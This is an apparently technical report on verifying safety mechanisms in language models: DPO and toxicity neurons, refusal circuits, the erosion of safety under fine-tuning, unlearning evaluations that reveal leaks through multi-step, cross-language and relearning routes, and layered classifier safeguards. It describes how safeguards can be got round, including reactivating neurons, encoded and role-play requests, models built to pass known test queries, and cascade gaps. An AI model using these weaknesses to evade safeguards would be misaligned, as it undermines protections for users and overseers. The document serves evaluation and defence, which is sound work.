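Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on prompts that each come with a preferred and a rejected answer. It makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the original model as the reference point. For a prompt x with preferred answer y₊ and rejected answer y₋, the loss is

−log σ(β[r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)])

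where r(x, y) is the logarithm of the answer's probability in the trained model divided by its probability in the frozen copy, β is a scaling factor, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1.

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make GPT-2 medium produce less toxic text, then looked for the cause inside the model. They first trained a probe on the model's activations to recognise toxic comments, which gave them a direction for toxicity. Each feed-forward neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation, so they could search for neurons whose vectors pointed the same way as the probe. Several of these vectors promoted swear words and insults.

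On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, DPO lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208. The weights, including the toxic neurons' vectors, had barely changed, but those neurons were less active. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had taught the model to bypass the toxic neurons without removing its ability to produce toxic text. They also found that reactivating the neurons brought the toxicity back.

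This explanation was reasonable, and subtracting a single toxic neuron's vector did lower the toxicity score to 0.305. But the subtraction was much cruder than any change from DPO training, and a fall in the neurons' activity during training does not show how much of the improvement it caused.

### Patching the neurons to their trained values

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, measured that share. Lee is one of the paper's authors. They took each model as it was before DPO and set the activations of its 256 most toxic-aligned neurons to the average values those neurons had after DPO. The rest of the model ran as before. The share of DPO's effect that the neurons reproduce is

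share = (toxicity before − toxicity with neurons patched) / (toxicity before − toxicity after DPO)

For GPT-2 medium, this is (0.545 − 0.465) / (0.545 − 0.210), or 23.9 per cent. The scores differ from the earlier study's because Yang and colleagues used a different toxicity classifier. The last two columns of the table show the results when they patched a far larger set of neurons in four groups. The shares in the final column are calculated from their scores.

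| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Share | Four groups patched | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% | 0.139 | 121% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% | 0.278 | 85% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% | 0.260 | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% | 0.138 | 117% |

The toxic neurons account for at most about a quarter of the effect, and in two models for almost none of it. Yang and colleagues trace the rest to small activation shifts that add up across hundreds of thousands of neurons in the feed-forward networks. A neuron with activation m and vector v contributes m(v·w) to toxicity, where w is the toxicity direction. If v·w is 0.5 and DPO lowers m from 2.0 to 1.9, the contribution falls from 1.00 to 0.95. A neuron pointing away from toxicity, with v·w = −0.5, reduces toxicity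 by the same amount if its activation rises from 1.0 to 1.1.

The four groups are defined by whether a neuron points towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative before DPO. They include only the 52 to 58 per cent of neurons in each model whose contribution to toxicity fell. The contributions of the others rose, partly cancelling the improvement. Lee and colleagues had considered only neurons that point towards toxicity and have positive activations. In Llama, Yang and colleagues patched all the neurons of this kind whose contribution fell, roughly 61,000, and reproduced only 3 per cent of DPO's effect. Adding the other three groups one at a time raised the share to 12, 41 and 85 per cent. The final group seems to add the most, but they report only one order, and a group's apparent contribution can depend on which others have already been patched.

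The positive result is weaker than the correction. Yang and colleagues chose the four groups from changes in the helpful direction and left out those that opposed it, so it is unsurprising that the groups can outdo DPO. The groups also contain half the neurons, which barely narrows down where the effect is located. The patches replace varying activations with averages, and they slightly reduced one measure of language quality. A single toxicity direction may also be too simple. When Yang and colleagues tried three directions in GPT-2 medium, many neurons pointed towards toxicity on one and away from it on another.

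The experiment inserts trained activations into the untrained model, so it measures their effect there. It does not measure how much toxicity would return if someone restored the old activations in the trained model, so the reactivation result from 2024 can still be correct. An attacker may be able to defeat a safeguard through neurons that did little to create it.

### Shares by request type

A verifier can apply the same calculation to refusal, one request pathway at a time. Suppose a developer claims that a small group of components carries most of the effect of safety training. The verifier sets those components in the earlier model to their trained values and measures harmful compliance. The numbers below are hypothetical.

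| Request type | Before training | Components patched | After training | Share explained | Left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 90% | 20% | 6% | 83% | 14 points |
| Weapons | 90% | 76% | 6% | 17% | 70 points |
| Requests in code words | 80% | 79% | 78% | 50% | 1 point |

When the pathways are pooled with equal weights, the components explain half of the effect, but that figure fits neither fraud nor weapons. The developer would learn a lot about the protection against fraud from monitoring the components, and very little about the protection against weapons. The third row shows why a share should be reported with the underlying rates. The components explain half of the improvement, but the improvement is only 2 points and the pathway is still open.

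For weapons, the verifier would next patch other components until the unexplained part shrank, using random sets of the same size as a control. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) gives a reason to expect such differences between categories. The researchers removed from each harm category's signal whatever overlapped with a general harm signal. What remained could still trigger refusal, though how well varied among the three models. It could also strengthen the general signal in later layers, even though the two were at right angles where the researchers intervened. A weapons-specific signal may therefore depend on the general one in later layers, and if so, it is not an independent backup.

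### How the training method shapes the refusal circuit

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (September 2026) compared three alternatives to DPO for safety training, starting each time from a pretrained model. The first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model to imitate example answers. The second adds written reasoning to the examples about why a request is safe or harmful. The third, odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), uses preferred and rejected answers, as DPO does, but needs no frozen copy of the model.

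The table gives the share of harmful prompts that got an unsafe answer on two benchmarks, WildJailbreak and StrongREJECT, and the share of harmless prompts that the model refused.

| Model | Training | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| | SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
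| | ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| | SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| | ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| | SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| | ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

The size of the training effect depends heavily on the test. Training Llama with reasoning lowered unsafe answers by 59 points on StrongREJECT but by only 10 on WildJailbreak. ORPO looks strongest overall, but some of its advantage may come from its training data. It needs pairs of answers, so Nguyen and colleagues trained it on 11,179 prompts built from the safety data, while the two SFT methods used 16,000 harmless and 4,000 safety-related prompts.

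The circuit experiments patched one component at a time, replacing its value in a harmful prompt's run with its value from a harmless prompt. An effect of 1 means the replacement moved the model all the way to its harmless-prompt behaviour. A negative effect means the component had been reducing refusal.

In Llama after SFT, the largest effect was −0.33, from an attention head that opposed refusal. That head's effect was −0.15 after ORPO and −0.20 after training with reasoning, when one feed-forward block had the largest effect, at +0.90. In Gemma, effects after SFT and ORPO were even across all the components tested, from +0.24 to +0.47. After training with reasoning they were mixed, with one feed-forward block at −0.44 and attention heads close to zero. In Qwen, feed-forward blocks had the largest effects with every method. In all three models, the refusal directions after SFT and ORPO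 were closer to each other than to the direction after training with reasoning.

Nguyen and colleagues call Gemma's even pattern redundant, which seems doubtful because replacing one of several redundant components should change little. Five effects of 0.24 already add up to 1.2, so these components probably depend on one another or pass along the same signal, unless replacing them together would push the model well past its behaviour on harmless prompts. Testing a joint replacement would help settle the question.

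The methods also left different weaknesses. After SFT, Llama and Gemma were especially vulnerable to attacks that reframe a request, for example as role play. Qwen resisted these better but remained vulnerable to encoded requests. Nguyen and colleagues link this to the balance between attention heads and feed-forward blocks. Their explanation is plausible but rests on a correlation across three models of similar size. Their refusal labels were also somewhat unstable. When they ran the same model twice, responses to 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance.

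Circuits can shift within a single training run too. In SafeEvo, Yu and colleagues followed a refusal circuit through 20 saved copies of Llama-3-8B, and the overlap between successive circuits fell from 98 to 78 per cent. Circuits found by independent searches of the same copy overlapped by only 26 per cent, so a difference between two circuits does not by itself show that training moved the mechanism. If the developer changes the training, a verifier who wants to reuse a circuit has to test again whether disabling it removes refusal.

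### Losing safety after further fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a finished chat model for a particular job, and this can weaken its safeguards even when the new data are harmless. Seth and colleagues measured the average refusal rate on seven benchmarks for 16 such models made with SafeTune, and it fell in 15. Fine-tuning on programming data lowered the rate by 0.3 points in one model and 64.5 points in another.

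Chance also affects how much safety a model loses in fine-tuning. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) repeated each fine-tuning run with five random seeds, which change details such as the order of the data. In the most extreme case, changing only the seed raised harmful compliance from 73 to 82 per cent. When they fine-tuned a model on its own answers to the same questions as a control, most of the loss of safety disappeared, so the new content caused more of the loss than the fine-tuning procedure did. They tested the models on SORRY-Bench but reported only the overall loss, not the loss in each category.

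Evidence on whether safety protections weaken together across categories is mixed and fairly limited. The clearest case of a uniform loss comes from image generators. *SPQR* (2025) compares methods for stopping these models from producing unsafe pictures. Two of the methods lost their effect almost equally across categories after harmless fine-tuning. Others weakened less, but also in every category.

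Text classifiers show a less even pattern. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026), harmless fine-tuning raised the overall failure rate of the guard model WildGuard from 9.2 to 17.1 per cent, but the rate stayed at 6.2 per cent for harassment and 10.0 per cent for economic harm. Those two rates are consistent with one failure in 16 prompts and one failure in 10. With so few prompts, a category could get considerably worse without the test detecting it.

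A general safety benchmark can miss a loss of safety in a specialised domain. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate for general harmful requests fell only from 91.5 to 87.5 per cent. On prompts designed to elicit unfair lending, refusals fell from 8.3 per cent to zero, and the share of answers that justified decisions by traits such as sex or religion rose from 66.7 to 95.8 per cent. These percentages fit a test of 24 prompts, which would mean that refusals fell from two to none and biased answers rose from 16 to 23. The increase in biased answers is more informative than the fall in refusals, but the model already gave biased answers to most of these prompts before fine-tuning.

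Losses can be uneven across categories even when all the categories share one mechanism. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) attributes the damage to disrupted routing near the output, where refusals are produced. Suppose a model refuses whenever a shared signal exceeds 2, and the signal varies within each category with a standard deviation of 1. It averages 5 for weapons requests and 3 for fraud. If fine-tuning lowers every signal by 1.5, refusals of weapons requests fall from 99.9 to 93.3 per cent, while refusals of fraud requests fall from 84.1 to 30.9 per cent. A verifier who can read the signal before fine-tuning could find the categories closest to the threshold and test those most afterwards.

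## Testing every route to unlearned knowledge

A model that refuses a dangerous request still has the knowledge to answer it. Unlearning aims to produce a model that cannot supply that knowledge, however a user asks. Coverage is therefore easy to define, but it is hard to test because there are many ways to reach the same fact.

Suppose a developer edits a model so that it forgets who wrote *The Shining*. Besides asking directly, a user could describe the book by its hero instead of its title, use another form of the author's name, ask in Turkish, or collect related facts and infer the answer. An edit that blocks only the direct question leaves the other routes open.

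For unlearning, a whole-mechanism ablation compares the model before and after the edit. Researchers usually report the result as average accuracy on a forget set, a collection of questions about the target knowledge. The per-pathway result reports accuracy separately for direct questions, aliases, inferences and languages. Xu and colleagues propose a pass rule that resembles coverage. The target's remaining influence must stay below a limit on every listed path, while the model keeps its other abilities and changes little elsewhere. If the evaluator has not tested a listed path, the claim of removal is unsupported.

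Older tests covered few routes to unlearned knowledge. Shah, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unlearning Mirage*, compared five established benchmarks and found that none included questions requiring several steps of reasoning. They cite a 2024 paper by Lynch and colleagues, *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, among the early evidence that models keep traces of erased information.

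### How unlearning methods work

| Method | What it does |
|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Trains the model to make the correct answers in the forget set less likely |
| Preference methods | Train the model to prefer "I don't know" to the correct answer (DPO), or treat the correct answer as a rejected one (negative preference optimisation, NPO) |
| Task vectors | Subtract the weight changes produced by overtraining a copy on the forget set |
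| Representation misdirection (RMU) | Pushes activations for the target material towards a chosen vector and keeps other activations near their original values |
| Logit difference | Subtracts the output scores of a helper model trained on the forget set |
| In-context unlearning | Adds an instruction to behave as if the model did not know the facts |

With task vectors, if overtraining raises a weight from 1.0 to 1.2, unlearning subtracts that increase from the original weight, giving 0.8. In-context unlearning doesn't change the weights, so it can only suppress knowledge. The other methods usually do change them, but that doesn't guarantee that the knowledge is removed. Unlearning one fact tends to damage others, so developers often combine gradient ascent or a preference method with training on facts the model should keep.

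### Questions of one, two and three steps

Shah and colleagues use the model itself to generate their test questions before unlearning. They ask it about a person, break its answers into short facts such as "Stephen King wrote *The Shining*", and then ask about each new name that comes up. The facts form a knowledge graph, in which each name is a point and each fact links two names. To keep the graph manageable, they ask about fewer names at each level. For one set of famous people, the average graph had about 58 names after one level, 104 after two and 141 after three.

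A question can then follow one or more links. "Who wrote *The Shining*?" is a one-step question. "Who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance?" takes two steps, because the model has to identify the book first. A three-step question might describe Torrance only as the winter caretaker of the Overlook Hotel.

The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on such questions about famous people. The last column is the accuracy after unlearning divided by the original accuracy.

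| Steps | Original model | After unlearning, average of 12 methods | Share of accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 98.6% | 20.1% | 20% |
| Two | 97.2% | 27.0% | 28% |
| Three | 84.1% | 33.9% | 40% |

The original model is less accurate on three-step questions than on one-step questions, but the unlearned models are more accurate on the three-step questions. They retain about twice as much of the original accuracy on three-step questions as on one-step questions. Accuracy rose with each added step for all 12 methods. It rose from 11.2 to 28.1 per cent with logit difference, the method that left the least knowledge, and from 28.3 to 54.1 per cent with task vectors. Two other models showed the same pattern on average.

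Aliases made a smaller difference. When the researchers replaced the intermediate name in two-step questions with another name for the same thing, average accuracy rose from 27.0 to 29.4 per cent. Prompting the models to solve the questions step by step left accuracy almost unchanged, at 26.9 per cent.

The methods also removed knowledge they were supposed to leave. Accuracy on facts one link away from the target, such as the name of the protagonist of *The Shining*, fell from 98.9 to 61.7 per cent on average. An edit can therefore leave some routes to the target open while damaging knowledge the model should keep, and stronger unlearning may close those routes only by doing more damage.

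Generating questions from the model's own answers works well for knowledge about celebrities. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that it is much harder for expert knowledge, such as dangerous biology, because models answer inconsistently. This is a serious limitation for safety testing because expert knowledge is often the target. The graph also contains only what the model mentioned, so it can miss a route that an expert would think of.

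### A candidate explanation for the leaks

To investigate why longer questions can still retrieve unlearned knowledge, Shah and colleagues used a tool that translates a model's internal activations into words. In the original Llama model, the answer to a direct question usually emerged in the intermediate layers. For a two-step question, the book emerged in layers 1 to 11 and the author in layers 12 to 32. They suggest that unlearning disrupts the dominant route, which direct questions use, but leaves largely intact the later route, which two-step questions use.

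The paper's analysis presents this as a candidate explanation, although its abstract is more confident. The caution is appropriate because the experiment shows where the original model works out each name, but not whether unlearned models use the later route to answer or whether cutting it would stop them. The layer ranges may also overlap, since layers 12 to 32 include part of the middle of the model. A stronger test would disable the proposed route in an unlearned model and check whether this lowered accuracy on two-step questions when a random ablation of the same size did not.

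### Six reasoning structures

Linking facts in a chain is only one way to reason. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, built questions with six logical structures and used them to test six unlearning methods on three models. Their score, forget quality, is

forget quality = 1 − accuracy after unlearning / accuracy before unlearning

A score of 100 per cent means the model no longer answers any of the questions correctly, and zero means accuracy has not changed. The table gives the results for task vectors on Llama-3.1-8B.

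| Type of question | What the model has to do | Forget quality | Share of accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Recall the fact | 59.0% | 41.0% |
| Chained facts | Follow one fact to another | 63.5% | 36.5% |
| Rule and case | Apply a general rule to an example | 52.7% | 47.3% |
| Identity | Carry a property over to another name for the same thing | 39.8% | 60.2% |
| Shared property | Find what two things have in common | 69.4% | 30.6% |
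| Elimination | Rule out alternatives | 34.9% | 65.1% |
| Failed consequence | Reason back from something that did not happen | 27.6% | 72.4% |

If the original model had answered 80 per cent of the questions of each type, the unlearned one would still answer 29 per cent of the chained questions and 58 per cent of the failed-consequence questions. The seven scores average 49.6 per cent, which hides this difference. A verifier who tested only direct and chained questions would think that indirect questions were slightly safer than direct ones.

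Shah and colleagues used the same method and model but found the opposite for chained questions. They used different facts and settings, so a verifier cannot assume that a route will be equally risky in every test.

Which route is hardest to block also depends on the unlearning method. Elimination questions were among the hardest to block for gradient ascent, NPO and task vectors. PALU, which intervenes on the first tokens of sensitive answers, often blocked elimination well but failed on other types of question. In Qwen3-14B, its forget quality was 80.4 per cent on direct questions and 79.8 per cent on elimination, but −0.9 per cent on failed-consequence questions, where the model was slightly more accurate than before unlearning.

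Some scores were far below zero. A method that shifts the model's attention away from important words scored −54.8 per cent on rule-and-case questions in Llama, which means accuracy rose by more than half from its original level. Since accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent, the original model must have answered at most 65 per cent of these questions correctly. Unlearning may have raised accuracy by changing how the model approaches the questions or words its answers, without adding knowledge.

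### Correct answers without the forgotten fact

Another problem with these scores is that some questions may not require the target knowledge. In one of Qian and colleagues' examples, every student of Dumbledore learns advanced magic, Entity X does not, and the model is asked what follows. Someone who has never heard of Dumbledore could answer that Entity X is not his student. If many failed-consequence questions are like this, the model's high accuracy on them after unlearning partly measures logical reasoning. Human reviewers checked that sampled questions broke down into the intended facts, but this does not show that a model needs the forgotten fact to answer.

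Guessing creates a similar difficulty for elimination questions. To correct for both, let a be the accuracy before unlearning, b the accuracy after it, and g the accuracy of a comparable model that never learned the facts. Then

knowledge left = (b − g) / (a − g)

In a hypothetical test, the original model scores 95 per cent on both direct and elimination questions. A model that never learned the facts scores zero on the direct questions and 50 per cent on the elimination questions, because each elimination question leaves two possible answers.

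| Question | Before unlearning | After unlearning | Never learned | Forget quality | Knowledge left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 95% | 25% | 0% | 74% | 26% |
| Elimination | 95% | 60% | 50% | 37% | 22% |

Unlearning looks twice as effective on direct questions when measured by forget quality, but after the correction, about the same amount of knowledge remains on both routes. Neither multi-step study reports how well a model without the target knowledge would do, so both give better evidence that routes differ than of how much knowledge remains on each.

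### Facts that imply the forgotten fact

A user may be able to reconstruct a fact that the model never outputs. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that has unlearned the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano. If the model retains the facts that the mountain has a summit crater and that volcanic activity forms craters, someone can infer from them that it is a volcano.

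Wei and colleagues selected 200 target facts for each of two models. After unlearning, they asked the models about related facts from a public database and kept those the models confirmed with enough confidence. They then gave these facts to a stronger language model, which rated from 0 to 5 how well the facts supported the target. The effectiveness score is the average relative fall in this rating. A drop from 5 to 2, for example, gives (5 − 2) / 5 = 0.6.

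When the researchers considered related facts as well as the target, unlearning effectiveness fell by at least 20 per cent in most settings. With SCRUB on Llama-3-8B, the score fell from 0.959 to 0.658. Some of the largest percentage drops are less meaningful because unlearning had almost no effect to begin with. In one setting, the score fell from 0.037 to −0.003, a drop of 108 per cent.

Removing the supporting facts also changes the model's responses to neighbouring facts that it should keep. The SCRUB model gave the same response as before for only 14.5 per cent of these neighbouring facts. Among the Llama edits that preserved at least 80 per cent of those responses, the best effectiveness score with related facts included was 0.585.

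In this test, the stronger model draws the inference, so the result measures what a capable questioner could reconstruct. Such reconstruction is a realistic threat, but unlearning may be unable to prevent it if the supporting facts are ordinary science. For example, completely forgetting volcanoes would mean forgetting much of geology. The developer therefore has to state which inferences the model should block, and the verifier can test only those.

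### Knowledge that survives in another language

In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen2.5-7B facts about fictional authors in one language, made it unlearn some of those facts in the same or another language, and then asked it about them. Because these writers were invented, the facts had not appeared in the model's earlier training. The table gives the score out of 100 for answers in the language the model learned the facts in.

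| Language used for unlearning | Learned and asked in English | Learned and asked in Turkish |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 99 |
| English | 3 | 44 |
| Chinese | 86 | 82 |
| German | 76 | 70 |
| Russian | 80 | 83 |
| Turkish | 77 | 4 |

Unlearning worked well in the language of the original lessons but transferred poorly from most other languages. The main exception was that unlearning in English more than halved the Turkish score. Before unlearning, the model that learned the facts in Turkish had scored only 11 when asked in English, so the English questions seem to have reached knowledge that it could not express well in English.

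The researchers confirmed that the language of the answer affects the score. The model that had learned the facts in English scored 11 on German questions when it answered in German, and 61 points higher when they told it to answer in English. A verifier who saw only the German answers would underestimate what the model knew. Verifiers therefore need to record the question language, the answer language and the score before unlearning for each language test.

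Xiang and colleagues also compared the models' activations before and after unlearning. The early and middle layers changed little, while the later layers changed more, which suggests that unlearning mostly interfered with expressing the answer. Intervening on the activations restored about half of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90 per cent in Gemma. The team used the forgotten facts to choose the intervention's strength because they wanted to estimate the largest possible leak, so an attacker without those facts might recover less. Random interventions of the same strength recovered much less, which is good evidence that at least part of the knowledge remained in the weights.

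This finding does not fit well with how Shah and colleagues explain multi-step leaks. They assume that unlearning disrupts intermediate layers and leaves a later route intact. The studies used different models, and different unlearning methods may also affect different layers.

Average accuracy in each language can hide another kind of leak. If a model forgets half of the facts in English and the other half in Spanish, it scores 50 per cent in both languages, but every fact remains available in one of them. To detect this, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Beyond Language*, take the target facts that a model gets wrong in one language and count how many it still gets right in another. They taught Llama-3.1-8B invented personal facts in eight languages and kept two more, Afrikaans and Spanish, for testing.

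After NPO unlearning with a forget set containing 1 per cent of the data, an average of 15 per cent of the facts forgotten in one of the eight languages survived in another. With a forget set containing 3 per cent, the figure was 37 per cent. Survival in the two unused languages was lower, at 10 and 12 per cent. Facts that the model got wrong in English survived elsewhere less often than facts it got wrong in most other languages.

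These figures average over pairs of languages. A user can try every language and needs only one to work, so the share of facts available in at least one language is at least as high and could be much higher. However, the score counts a wrong answer as forgotten even if the model also got it wrong before unlearning. A clearer report would select facts the original model knew in both languages and give the share that survived unlearning in at least one.

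### Relearning and collapse

When a model answers wrongly after unlearning, it may have lost the knowledge or may only have stopped expressing it. Qian and colleagues tried three general recovery procedures that supplied none of the missing facts. Among the questions that Llama no longer answered correctly after gradient ascent, they restored correct answers to 42 to 86 per cent of direct questions and 56 to 89 per cent of multi-step questions, depending on the procedure.

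A relearning test gives the unlearned model a small amount of further training and measures how much accuracy returns. If the knowledge was only suppressed, a little training may restore it, while a model that has lost the knowledge should have to learn it again. Little recovery can therefore suggest successful removal, but a broken model may also recover little because it can no longer answer anything properly.

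Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, separate these cases by testing three kinds of text: the target material, related material the model should keep, and general text. For each kind, they calculate how sensitive the model's loss is to each weight. With L(x) the loss on text x, the sensitivity of weight θᵢ is

Fᵢ = average of (∂L(x) / ∂θᵢ)²

They then compare the list of sensitivities before and after unlearning:

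shift = length of (F before − F after) / length of F before

For example, if two weights have sensitivities of (3, 4) before unlearning and (3, 3) after it, the difference has length 1 and the original list has length 5, so the shift is 20 per cent. A large shift on general text suggests that unlearning damaged the model well beyond the target knowledge.

The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B on hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions. The table groups 11 unlearned models by how they changed. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text.

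| Change | Methods | Perplexity on general text, relative to the original | Accuracy regained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | ATU, RSV, Obliviate | 1.0 to 1.7 times | −0.2 to 0.6 points |
| Active, not collapsed | RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 1.0 to 1.1 times | 5.9 to 30.2 points |
| Collapsed | Gradient ascent, gradient difference, LoKU+FILA | Roughly 100 to 1,000 times | 0 to 1.2 points |

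The first and third groups both regained almost nothing, but for different reasons. The models in the first group had lost little of the target knowledge, so they had little to regain. Those in the third group scored about as well as guessing on the target questions, but they had also lost much of their general ability. Someone who looked only at accuracy before and after relearning could mistake the third group for the most secure.

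RMU seemed to perform much better on general text, but it regained 27.4 points. How much a gain matters also depends on the size of the original loss. DPO had lowered target accuracy by only 9.3 per cent of its starting value, so even a small gain could be a complete recovery.

This experiment covers one model and one relearning budget, and Ataee and Triantafillou state that their sensitivity measures cannot show whether knowledge is gone. The relearning data can also teach the model the tested facts. A fair control is to give the same training to a model that never learned those facts, or to test facts that are not in the relearning data. If the unlearned model improves much faster than the control, it probably kept some of the knowledge.

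### Comparing with a model that never learned the facts

Retraining a model without the target data provides a reference for unlearning. This is usually too expensive for large models but practical in small experiments. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) taught invented facts to nine models with 360 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Across 45 combinations of model and random seed, they trained matching reference models on the same sequence of data without the facts to be forgotten.

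A common check compares the unlearned model with the reference on the exact wording used in training. Yang and Yeung found that this check could favour models that still retained the facts. On new paraphrases, the models it rated as adequate had a loss 2.82 nats below that of a model that never learned the facts, which corresponds to a probability about 17 times as high (e^2.82 ≈ 17).

Methods that trained directly against the facts mostly suppressed the wording used in training. On new paraphrases, 77 to 87 per cent of the resulting models failed a test for remaining knowledge. Methods that edited the weights more directly made models forget the facts more reliably under new wording, but did more damage to facts the model should have kept.

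The test for remaining knowledge compares the facts the model was meant to forget with similar invented facts that no model ever learned. It needs no retrained model. For each fact, the researchers measure how much the unlearned model's loss differs from its loss before it learned any of the facts. If its loss relative to that baseline is consistently lower for the target facts than for the comparison facts, the model has probably retained the target facts.

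This test cannot detect retained knowledge if it uses too few comparison facts. With four forgotten facts and four comparison facts, there are 70 ways to choose which four rank as easiest, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, or 1.4 per cent. After correction for testing 20 models at once, a model fails only if its p-value is below 0.25 per cent. No model could therefore fail, however much knowledge it retained, and none of the 820 unlearned models did. With 16 comparison facts, the smallest possible p-value is 1/4,845, or about 0.02 per cent, and 498 models failed.

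On a separate set of test models, the test rejected the fully knowledgeable model in all 45 cases and accepted the retrained reference in 44. But passing does not show that a model has completely forgotten the facts. Of the 322 unlearned models that passed, only 28 per cent were statistically equivalent, within the variation between retrainings, to a model that never learned them.

Retrained models vary considerably. When Yang and Yeung retrained the same reference again, the difference in loss on individual facts was 0.93 nats at the 90th percentile. They also tried a stricter standard, which set fixed limits on damage to other facts and on recovery after relearning, but the retrained reference met it in only 1 of the 45 cases. A sensible limit therefore has to be based on how several retrained models behave, because demanding zero damage or an exact match would reject even a model that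 never saw the target data.

### The limit of testing by queries

Comparing a model with a retrained reference can still miss knowledge that the test questions don't cover. Yang and Yeung argue that a finite number of queries cannot certify unlearning. For any fixed list of questions, a model could answer those questions exactly as the retrained reference does and answer everything else as the original model does. It would pass every test and still have the knowledge, and some such model remains possible however long the list is.

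Yang and Yeung showed that this problem can occur in practice by building models that retained the facts but suppressed the answers. These models passed all the output tests in 12 of 45 cases. Yang and Yeung therefore limit their method to models that were not designed to pass it. Xu and colleagues also treat matching answers on a finite set of prompts as insufficient. Their definition of exact unlearning requires the weights to have the same probability distribution as they would after retraining.

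Testing is still useful despite this argument. An ordinary unlearning method is unlikely to produce a model that fails every question on a secret list but no others. Testers can also use randomly chosen secret questions to bound how often knowledge remains on the routes those questions represent, with the usual sample sizes.

A verifier can keep some phrasings, reasoning structures and languages secret until the developer has finished the edit. If the model still shows the unlearned knowledge when tested with any of these, the developer has to repair it. The verifier then needs new questions, because the developer could train the model to fail the ones already revealed.

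## Classifiers and layered safeguards

Many deployed systems combine a model's own refusals with classifiers around it, so a harmful request has to get past several safeguards in turn. Anyone verifying such a system needs to know which safeguards stop the same requests and which requests get past every safeguard.

### Three safeguards and their off switches

In a common arrangement, an input classifier scores the user's prompt and blocks it if the score is too high. If the prompt gets through, the model either refuses or starts to answer. An output classifier scores the answer as the model generates it and can cut it off.

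A verifier can switch off a classifier by letting everything through regardless of its score. A model's refusals can't be switched off this way, so developers often substitute a helpful-only model, trained to answer every request. That model may also differ from the normal one in ways other than refusal.

Switching off one safeguard also changes what the next one receives. With refusal off, the output classifier receives fewer apologies and more answers with detailed instructions, which may be easier to recognise as harmful. A catch rate measured in one setting may therefore not hold in the other.

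Verifiers also have to test the complete system, because it can fail to block an answer that its classifier has correctly flagged. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a trial at Anthropic in which an implementation error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

### Two classifiers and 1,000 harmful requests

Suppose a model would answer all 1,000 harmful requests in a test set, and two classifiers, A and B, check every request. Each catches 900, including 850 that both catch.

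| Which classifier catches the request | Requests |
|---|---|
| Both | 850 |
| Only A | 50 |
| Only B | 50 |
| Neither | 50 |

With both classifiers on, 50 requests get through. Removing either one raises the misses to 100, and removing both raises them to 1,000. A verifier who tried only the single removals might credit each classifier with 50 catches, or 100 in all, although together they stop 950. Either classifier can stop the other 850 on its own, so removing just one doesn't let them through.

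These totals don't show which requests get through. The 50 misses could be spread over 20 categories of 50 requests each, with two or three misses per category, or they could be all 50 requests about stalking a former partner, which would leave that category with no protection.

The totals also depend on how the developer connects the classifiers. In a cascade, a classifier that uses little compute checks everything, and one that uses more checks only what the first flags. If A and B formed a cascade that blocked only what both flagged, 150 requests would get through. Switching A off and sending everything to B would reduce the misses to 100, so the system would be safer with one classifier disabled.

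Designers limit this problem by setting a low threshold for flagging at the first stage. In the production system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, the first stage passed about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second, while the whole system refused 0.05 per cent. But a harmful exchange that the first stage misses never reaches the second.

### Testing every combination

A factorial ablation tests all 2^k on-off combinations of k safeguards, so three safeguards require eight tests. The table gives harmful-compliance rates for a hypothetical system whose model answers every request when all three are off.

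| Input classifier | Refusal | Output classifier | Weapons questions | Phishing emails | Weapons questions in a rare language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | On | 2% | 5% | 90% |
| Off | On | On | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| On | Off | On | 4% | 100% | 90% |
| On | On | Off | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| On | Off | Off | 12% | 100% | 100% |
| Off | On | Off | 28% | 5% | 100% |
| Off | Off | On | 12% | 100% | 90% |
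| Off | Off | Off | 100% | 100% | 100% |

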